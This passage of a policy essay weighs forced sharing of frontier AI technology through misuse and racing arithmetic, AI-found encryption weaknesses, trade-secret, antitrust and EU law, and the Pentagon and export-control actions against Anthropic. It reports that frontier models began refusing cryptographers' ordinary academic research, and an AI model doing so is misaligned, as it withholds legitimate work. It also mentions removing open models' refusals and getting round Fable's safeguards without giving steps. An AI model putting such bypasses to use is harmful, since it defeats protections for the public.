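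A start-up that had the leading developer's training recipe but couldn't rent enough computing power would be in much the same position as a telephone maker in 1957 that had Bell's patents but nobody to sell to.

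## Misuse, racing and the risks of spreading the technology

The safety objection to forced sharing is that each additional holder of a dangerous capability may misuse it or lose control of it. A start-up that obtained a leading developer's methods and enough chips to use them would add competition, but it could also cause a disaster. Repealing a disclosure law would not recover the copies already shared.

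### The arithmetic of more holders

Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of n holders causes a disaster within a year is:

1 − 0.99^n

| Holders | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 4 | 4 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 10 | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
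| 100 | 63 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |

Real holders' failures wouldn't be independent. If a hundred companies ran copies of the same model, one hidden flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case where all of them fail or none do, the yearly chance of any disaster stays at 1 per cent, but a hundred would happen at once. The average is one disaster a year whether the failures are independent or linked.

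The risk would also differ between holders. Four careful holders with a 0.1 per cent chance each and one reckless holder with a 20 per cent chance have a combined risk of about 20 per cent, nearly all of it from the reckless one. So it can matter more who receives a technology than how many do, which favours sharing with vetted recipients over publishing. The risk from each holder should also fall as defenders fix weaknesses, and rise if holders start skipping precautions to beat one another.

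Finally, many of the extra holders might get the capability anyway. Open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Claude Mythos Preview's arrived about five months after Anthropic restricted that model. If a law had raised the number of holders from four to a hundred at the start of that period, the chance of a disaster during it would have risen from under 2 per cent to 34 per cent, on the same assumptions. After that, the law would have made no difference. Short lags limit the extra risk from forced sharing, but five months could still matter a lot to people repairing their defences.

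### Weights, algorithms and access

Even supporters of open models accept that releasing weights is risky. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) concedes that people can remove an open model's refusals, sometimes very easily. If someone discovers a dangerous ability only after release, it may be impossible to withdraw the model, so society has to rely on other barriers, such as order checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

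Publishing algorithms gives fewer new actors a working model than publishing weights does, because anyone who wants to use the algorithms must also pay for a training run. But those who can pay are large companies and states, and they could build a model with no safeguards and keep improving it. Governments would still have some control, because they can restrict or monitor large clusters of chips even after the algorithms are public. The approach in *AI 2040*, publishing research but keeping weights inside guarded data centres, relies on this control.

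A developer can easily filter or cut off paid access, but it can't take back what a customer has already obtained, such as details of a previously unknown flaw in a bank's software or enough answers to train another model. A government that forced a developer to sell access could still stop most of the harm quickly if it changed its mind, so the safety objection to forced sales is much weaker than the one to publishing weights.

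### Arguments for spreading it anyway

In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, who later criticised Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing frontier models. Howard (2023) argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, and that regulators who tried would end up confining the public to a narrow interface while a few companies kept the full model. Criminals would steal the model, he argued, because it is only a file of numbers, and any large company or government could train its own for about $100 million. The most powerful technology would then belong to the rich and the unscrupulous. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and to protect places such as chemical laboratories.

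Some of this is out of date. Training a frontier model now costs far more than $100 million. Howard also expected people to train models by pooling their gaming computers, but the strongest models still come from companies with enormous data centres. He was right that models would spread, but they spread mainly because some companies chose to give them away.

The 2025 case for open models in AI Frontiers puts more weight on evidence. It would allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures couldn't reduce. It said that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", but that was no longer true of cyberattacks by April 2026, when Mythos Preview could build sophisticated ones by itself. Another problem with the rule is that proof that a model is dangerous may arrive after its release. AI Frontiers partly addresses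 this by suggesting that governments could require outside tests and a documented decision before release.

Defenders gain from powerful models too. In July 2026 Mythos Preview worked for about 60 hours, largely by itself, and found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency, NIST, was evaluating. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. An attacker could now find a secret key for its smallest test version in about 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, a 67-million-fold reduction. Its designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. Disclosure was easy to justify because HAWK was still a candidate and few people would have had to replace it. But if attackers need six months to exploit a published weakness and defenders need two years to remove it, publication leaves defenders exposed for 18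 months.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders might therefore contribute more to safety research than to making models more capable. But they could do much of that safety research with supervised access to a model.

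The last reply is that having only a few holders creates a danger of domination. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a British policy institute, treats centralised control as a risk in its own right and calls for governments to decentralise AI as deliberately as they pursue antitrust. Suppose the yearly chance of someone seizing control is 8 per cent with one holder and halves each time the number of holders doubles. Adding the 1 per cent chance of disaster per holder gives a total of about 9 per cent for one holder, 6 per cent for two or four, and 9 per cent again for eight. With a hundred holders, almost all the risk comes from misuse. These figures are invented, but they show why someone worried about both dangers could want neither a monopoly nor full publication.

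### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Developers may take more risks if they think a competitor is about to overtake them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race to create the first transformative AI. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1.
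- The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking fewer precautions helps a team win.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e measures enmity, from 0 for teams that don't mind who wins to 1 for teams that find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

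If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up:

Leader's safety = lead ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

The leader lowers its safety just far enough that the runner-up would rather lose than take the risks needed to overtake. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A lead of 1 or more would let the leader take every precaution.

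The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know no one's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
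| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. In the first row, such a team would raise both its chance of winning and its chance of causing a disaster by five percentage points if it cut its safety by 0.1, so it has no reason to cut. Teams that know they are weak or only narrowly ahead do have a reason.

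Developers can't return to that ignorance, because they test their own models and can buy their rivals'. The practical choice is between the last two columns, and the third row shows that public knowledge is safer when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot. The model therefore doesn't support secrecy in general, though it does suggest being careful about publicising a close race between bitter rivals.

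### Whether publication would remove the reward

*AI 2040* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that developers would have much less reason to race for a secret breakthrough if they had to publish it. The two arguments are partly about different things, because teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues learn how capable their rivals are but don't receive their technology. Under Total Research Transparency, they would get both the information and the technology.

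When the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, the formula gives the leader a safety of 0.5. If publication halves the lead and enmity stays the same, safety falls to 0.25. But publication could also reduce enmity, because losers who expect to share the winner's methods have less to fear from losing. If enmity falls to 0.2, safety rises to 1, and the leader can take every precaution. Publication makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

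Armstrong and colleagues themselves list sharing technology as a way to reduce enmity, and Bostrom similarly argues that developers have less reason to race if they expect to share the benefits of AI even when they lose. That expectation has to be believable, however, and Bostrom notes that a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't committed itself. A winner that publishes its methods but owns most of the chips would also keep much of the benefit, so its rivals would still have good reason to race.

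The other big difference is enforcement. Teams in the model can choose any level of safety, while in *AI 2040* governments ban dangerous training methods and inspectors watch the data centres. The model is therefore a better argument against a law that forces companies to publish while leaving them free to race than it is against the whole deal. The model also assumes a single finish line. If AI keeps improving with no decisive moment, a company that loses one round can win the next, so enmity should be lower from the start.

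### Bostrom's wider analysis

In 2017, Bostrom worried mainly that sharing code and research would bring competitors so close together that the leader couldn't pause without losing its lead. Some safety work may be possible only once a system is nearly finished. If this work took six months and the nearest rival was three months behind, the rival could overtake the leader after three months by skipping it. A close race also makes it hard to accept a safety measure that slows a system down. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

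The leading developers in 2026 already have only a short lead over their rivals, and forced sharing could remove most of it. But a short lead is a weak safeguard even without forced sharing. If a pause needed to last six months, the leader would have to persuade its rivals or a government to join it, whether or not the law made it share.

Bostrom agreed that openness would make it less likely for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. The Chatham House essay cites him on this risk, but his overall judgement of openness was less favourable. If some future weapon were cheap to make and very hard to defend against, a world with many independent holders of the technology might be unable to agree on restraint. Bostrom thought the political effects of openness would, on balance, probably increase the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

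If everyone had the same algorithms, computing power would matter more. Bostrom described it as fairly widely distributed, but five companies now own most of the world's AI computing power, so publishing algorithms might shift influence towards them and away from researchers with clever ideas.

Bostrom was much more positive about other kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good" if it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but could make the race worse. A legislature could follow this division fairly closely by making developers publish their safety methods while letting them keep their training recipes secret.

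### Foreign rivals

A national law can force only companies under its jurisdiction to share, but anyone abroad can read what they publish. Such one-sided sharing looks dangerous under both the arithmetic and the racing model, because it could add holders of the technology whom American regulators can't inspect, and it would narrow the gap between countries that may each see the other's victory as a catastrophe.

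In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that new and unexpected AI abilities could have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead. A large lead gives a government time to find out what a new model can do and prepare before anyone hostile has a similar one. This argument is weaker if the lead is only a few months or if spies can steal the research.

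Secrecy also doesn't stop foreign researchers from making discoveries themselves. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes this point about AI-assisted mathematics in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports caution about publishing dangerous results but not slowing the research that finds them, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. She has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but events that week supported her argument.

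### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They didn't name the algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's newer standards, which should also resist quantum computers.

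*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies had said much the same about the threat three days earlier, but that the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Britain's cyber agency learned of the discovery through classified channels. Its technology chief confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

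Officials may also have tried to stop further work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reported that the Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Reuters confirmed a pause at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The NSA has responded to such reports by saying it isn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

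People who worry about misuse can fairly argue that secrecy gave organisations time to fix their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Anyone who received the methods in December 2026 would have had months or years to attack systems that nobody had fixed. Having so few companies involved also helped, because officials could talk privately to three developers but not to a hundred.

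But the same people should expect the secrecy to be temporary. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, although both had unusually strong models, so this doesn't mean that everyone else is close. If the best open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, and if that lag applies to this kind of mathematics, people outside the leading companies could find similar weaknesses by the middle of 2027, or sooner if the original discoveries date from the summer. That would be well before Britain's deadline, so secrecy is useful here only if defenders act quickly.

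Small leaks can happen even sooner. In November many cryptographers had advance notice of a different Anthropic result, an attack on lattice cryptography that would need a quantum computer. One of them posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title, a code computed from the title and meant to prove later that he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how another person used Gemini and Fable to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash, which revealed the paper's subject but not the method.

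Supporters of openness can point to the confusion that arose because nobody said which algorithms were affected or how badly. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that speculation filled. Some people feared that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Naming the algorithms might have calmed them and helped defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look for weaknesses.

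Even so, it would be hard to argue that the companies should have published a working attack on day one, because defenders needed the warning and the replacement standards, and they got both without the methods. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) uses the lattice episode as a case study. Anthropic shared that result privately before publishing it, and Knodel thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Both sides could accept a rule that defenders hear first and everyone else gets the details later.

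A law based on Total Research Transparency would therefore need an exception for dangerous findings, since a public record of everything a research model wrote could include the attack itself. Whoever decided what fell under the exception would have a lot of power over research. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the cryptographer Paul Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that restrictions could let the NSA strangle independent work on encryption. He says that frontier models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic research they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Some of those colleagues may be best able to check whether the replacement standards are safe.

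## What governments may compel, and the power that compelling gives them

AI developers would almost certainly challenge in court an American law that made them share their secrets, arguing that the government was taking their property. Judges can also order a company to share under antitrust law, and European regulators have somewhat more freedom to do so. Emergency powers are faster than any of these, but they would mostly benefit the officials who use them and do little for competitors.

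### Trade secrets and compensation

A training recipe is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it from them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the law let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The result depended on when Monsanto had handed the data over:

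- Before 1972, no law promised to keep such data secret, so the government owed Monsanto nothing.
- From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to protect trade secrets, so the government could owe compensation if it broke that promise.
- After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could use and publish the data, and chose to submit it anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides. The government again owed nothing.

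Congress could copy the third arrangement by announcing that anyone who sells a frontier model must publish the training recipe. That requirement would be easier to defend for future models than for secrets developers already have. Confidential filings under laws such as California's SB 53 look more like the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978, because the state has promised to protect the filings.

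Later rulings have made the third arrangement less secure. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. In 2015 the Supreme Court decided, in a case about raisins, that selling produce is not a special privilege the government can grant in exchange for someone's property. A developer would compare its model to raisins. The government would compare it to pesticides, and that comparison becomes more convincing as models become more dangerous.

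If the developer won, it would usually get money, and the disclosure could go ahead. In the earlier example of a $2 billion model, each month sooner that rivals caught up cost the leader $100 million. The government might owe about $300 million if rivals were three months behind, or $1.2 billion if nobody would have caught up within a year. It would owe more if rivals could use the same methods in later models. The government could afford that once or twice, but a permanent duty to disclose could produce a new claim with every release, and the biggest claims would be for the secrets most worth sharing.

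### The weak duty to deal with rivals

American antitrust law generally lets a company, even a monopolist, choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had sold a joint ticket for years with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up sales for no apparent reason except to hurt its rival.

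In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of the law. Verizon had allegedly given rivals poor access to its telephone network, but it had never shared the network voluntarily. The Court also urged caution about forced sharing in general, because it can discourage investment, makes judges set prices and terms they know little about, and can help competitors collude.

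A developer that has always kept its weights secret has no earlier sharing arrangement to break. The closest AI equivalent of *Aspen Skiing* would be a lawsuit by a start-up that had paid for access to a dominant developer's model for years and lost that access on the day it launched a competing product. If the start-up won, the court would probably restore its paid access, but would be very unlikely to give it the weights or the training recipe.

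### Whether a frontier model is an essential facility

Some lower courts have gone further and required monopolists to share an essential facility, such as the only railway bridge into a city. The usual four-part test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983).

| Element | A leading model in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Probably not, because at least three developers have comparable models |
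| Competitors can't reasonably duplicate it | No, because open-weight developers match most abilities within three to seven months |
| The monopolist denies them access | Partly, because developers sell the use of their models but keep the weights and often ban customers from building competitors |
| Sharing is feasible | Yes for paid access if there are enough chips, but sharing weights is permanent and creates security risks |

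A much-quoted 1945 ruling treated 90 per cent of a market as enough for a monopoly, 60 to 64 per cent as doubtful and 33 per cent as too little. Based on revenue estimates from mid-2026, Anthropic had at most about 40 per cent of the generative AI market.

The first two elements could be met if AI research began to speed itself up and one developer pulled a year ahead. But a plaintiff could prove them only after that had happened, and the lawsuit would then take years. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court also declined to decide whether the essential facilities doctrine exists. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order sharing, so a disclosure law would probably weaken this kind of antitrust claim.

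Chips fit the first element better, since Nvidia has had 80 per cent or more of the market for AI graphics chips. But Nvidia sells to almost everyone, so a competitor would struggle to show that it had been shut out.

### Sharing as a remedy

Judges can order much more once they have found that a company broke the law. The AT&T decree on Bell's patents settled this kind of lawsuit. After an appeals court agreed in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, the company had to publish certain interfaces from 2002 and license the protocols that its servers used to communicate with Windows computers. Microsoft took so long to produce usable documentation that the court extended parts of the judgment, originally due to expire in 2007, until 2011. That documentation only had to let competitors' products connect to Windows, so a court should expect more trouble if it orders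 an AI developer to document a training recipe well enough for competitors to reproduce it.

The Google search case is the best recent example. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. In September 2025 he ordered Google to provide:

- a single copy of some of its index data, such as the addresses of web pages and when Google last visited them
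- some data on what people search for and click on, which Google uses to train its ranking systems
- search results and text adverts that competitors can show to their own users for up to five years, largely on ordinary commercial terms.

Only "qualified competitors" can get these. They must meet security standards, accept audits, show that they plan to compete in search, and pose no risk to national security. The Justice Department and the states that sued Google decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee. AI companies can apply. Mehta thought chatbots had already changed the market.

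Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, share its advertising data, or stop paying for default placement. He also cut the government's list of data to be shared down to what he could connect with Google's illegal conduct, and competitors don't get Google's ranking algorithms.

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google could otherwise use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future default placements, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Google wants the whole verdict overturned and says it won by having a better product (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).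 The two sides jointly asked the court to hear the case as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing about how to carry out the order, and Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that enforcers are demanding more than Mehta intended.

A separate case about Google's advertising technology ended similarly. According to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*, the judge told Google to open up its system for placing adverts but refused to break up the company. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges found Google had broken the law and then left it with its most dangerous competitive weapons. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported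 the government in both cases. But the two rulings are fairly encouraging for supporters of forced sharing, since both judges preferred making Google share to breaking it up.

The bigger problem for AI is that courts are slow. The government filed the search case in October 2020, when the strongest language model was GPT-3. If a court took as long over an AI monopoly, the technology it ordered the developer to share would be obsolete.

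### European law

European competition law also usually lets a dominant company refuse to share, but its exceptions are wider and come mainly from three cases.

| Case | What the company withheld | When a refusal is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| *Magill* (1995) | Television listings that a publisher needed for a weekly guide to all channels | It blocks a new product that people want, shuts out all competition in a related market, and has no good justification |
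| *IMS Health* (2004) | A map dividing Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting drug sales | All the *Magill* conditions hold, and the competitor wants to do more than copy the owner's product |
| *Microsoft* (2007) | Information needed to make other companies' servers work with Windows | It threatens effective competition, and it holds back technical progress even if it doesn't block a specific new product |

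In all three cases the competitor also had to show that it couldn't realistically do without the material. No competitor can show this about a frontier model while several similar ones are available. If one developer became dominant, a company that wanted that developer's weights to build a new kind of medical system would have a better claim than a rival that wanted to sell the same chatbot. The *Microsoft* ruling is more generous to rivals, but it was about making products work together, and the European Commission never demanded the source code of Windows.

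Access to a dominant developer's API might be easier to win than access to its weights. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to let an app for drivers of electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The Court held that if a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, an outsider doesn't have to prove that access is indispensable. An AI developer's API looks a lot like such a platform, unlike weights it has always kept to itself.

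The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids much of this litigation by setting duties in advance for very large platforms. It covers search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, among others, but has no separate category for AI models. The Commission might be able to treat a chatbot as a virtual assistant or as part of a search engine. Some rules on fair treatment would then apply, but none of them requires a company to hand over model weights.

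The DMA's closest equivalent to forced disclosure is a duty on the largest search engines to give competitors anonymised data on searches, clicks and rankings. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify what Google must share, including whether AI chatbots could receive it. Google has appealed against the resulting order (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It says the anonymisation isn't good enough to keep people's search histories private. This argument may be convenient for Google, but the same problem would arise if an AI developer had to share its users' chatbot conversations.

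A 2023 commentary from the European Policy Centre suggested using the DMA to turn dominant AI models and the cloud platforms that host them into something like public utilities, with a duty to treat customers fairly. This would spread access to AI without revealing how to build it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government threatened to use a much quicker method on Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts banned using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic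 dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as too dangerous to use or as too important to do without.

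The Pentagon had a serious argument. Hegseth said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the military. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company is free to turn down the government's business, but that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still prefer elected officials to make such decisions. Anthropic replied that it wasn't questioning military decisions, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

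Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains how far the Act might reach. Officials regularly use it to put the government at the front of the queue for an existing product. It also lets the president make companies accept contracts and allocate goods on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, but presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The legal position depends on what the government demands:

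- **Claude without the contractual limits.** The government could call this the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it has never offered anyone such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government.
- **A retrained Claude with no built-in refusals.** This looks much more like a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand. Forcing a company to train different values into its model might also violate its right to free speech.

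Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, compares the second demand to the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge rejected. The government would have a stronger case against Anthropic than it had against Apple, because the FBI relied on a law that gave it much less explicit power.

By the same reasoning, a demand for Claude's weights would probably fall between the two. The weights already exist, but Anthropic doesn't sell them, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. A demand for the training recipe would be even harder to describe as a purchase. The Act also lets the government gather information, and President Biden used that power to make developers report on their training and testing. It is a more natural basis for requiring disclosure to the state, though not to competitors.

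The government never carried out the threat. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) call the earlier threat probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history. That seems exaggerated, since the government never issued the order, but a threat can put pressure on companies even without one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do to them.

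### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, and that officials now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

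On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law defines a supply-chain risk partly as a risk that someone will "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority did not read these words as requiring bad intent, and so considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson said Congress meant deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that a company could now count as a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce a contract that the Pentagon finds too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, agrees with her.

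The judges in the majority were also reluctant to second-guess the military. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

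On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, the government will need the Defense Production Act less, because it can make a developer choose between dropping its restrictions and losing every customer that needs to use its products in defence work.

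### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it under export control law to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't separate these people from everyone else in time, so it turned both models off for all customers.

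Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

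Officials had some reason to act quickly. If Fable's extra safeguards failed, anyone with an account might have been able to use the hacking abilities that the government and Anthropic had agreed to restrict to a small group. If the danger is real, going a few weeks without a new model is a minor harm by comparison. But outsiders can't really judge the danger, because the only detailed account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

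Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its concerns. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

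Export controls generally don't apply to technology that is already public, so a law that made developers publish their research would take away part of the power that the government used in June. Supporters of publication could count this as an advantage, but security officials would probably see it as a good reason to oppose the law.

### Licensing in all but name

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models before release and expressly ruled out using that process to create a mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government has created one anyway. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with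 the government. OpenAI launched the model more widely in July, after the administration reportedly approved.

OpenAI may have agreed with the officials, or it may have feared the same treatment as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, assumes that fear played a part. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. It mainly objects that the president can do this in secret. He could give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

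A formal licence would be more burdensome on paper, but it would protect companies better in one respect, because a developer that is refused one can usually demand reasons and appeal. There is no decision to appeal when a developer has "voluntarily" delayed its model. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

### If the government receives the technology

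The American cases so far are mostly about controlling who can use a model. Forcing developers to hand over the model itself would give officials even more power. Suppose five developers have equally good models and a law makes each of them deposit its weights with the same agency. The public and competitors gain nothing, while the president, who already commands the army, can use all five models without asking anyone. If a developer refused to help with something illegal, the government could run its own copy of the model instead.

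This is a strong objection to giving one agency working copies. It is much weaker against publishing the model or sharing it with competitors, since the government would then be only one of many recipients. It is also weaker against inspection, because a team that answers to Congress could search a developer's records for hidden loyalties without taking the model away. Court-appointed experts could do the same in a lawsuit.

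If the state needs a deposit, the weights could be encrypted so that opening them requires both the agency and an independent custodian. A statute could ban officials from using the deposit for their own operations and require them to report each opening to Congress. These safeguards wouldn't stop a president who was prepared to break the law, but more people would have to cooperate, and some of them might refuse.

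The Center for American Progress recommends mandatory disclosure and judicial review of orders that restrict a model, and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the president. Review would also need to be fast. The June order lasted 18 days, so a right to a hearing within a week would have helped Anthropic, but a month would have been too long. The Washington ruling suggests that judges will defer to the military unless Congress specifies what the government has to prove.

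### If large companies shape the rules

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because those companies have the most expertise and lobbyists, and can afford to follow rules that their competitors can't. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would take about 0.03 per cent of the revenue of a developer with sales of $70 billion, but 40 per cent for a start-up with sales of $50 million.

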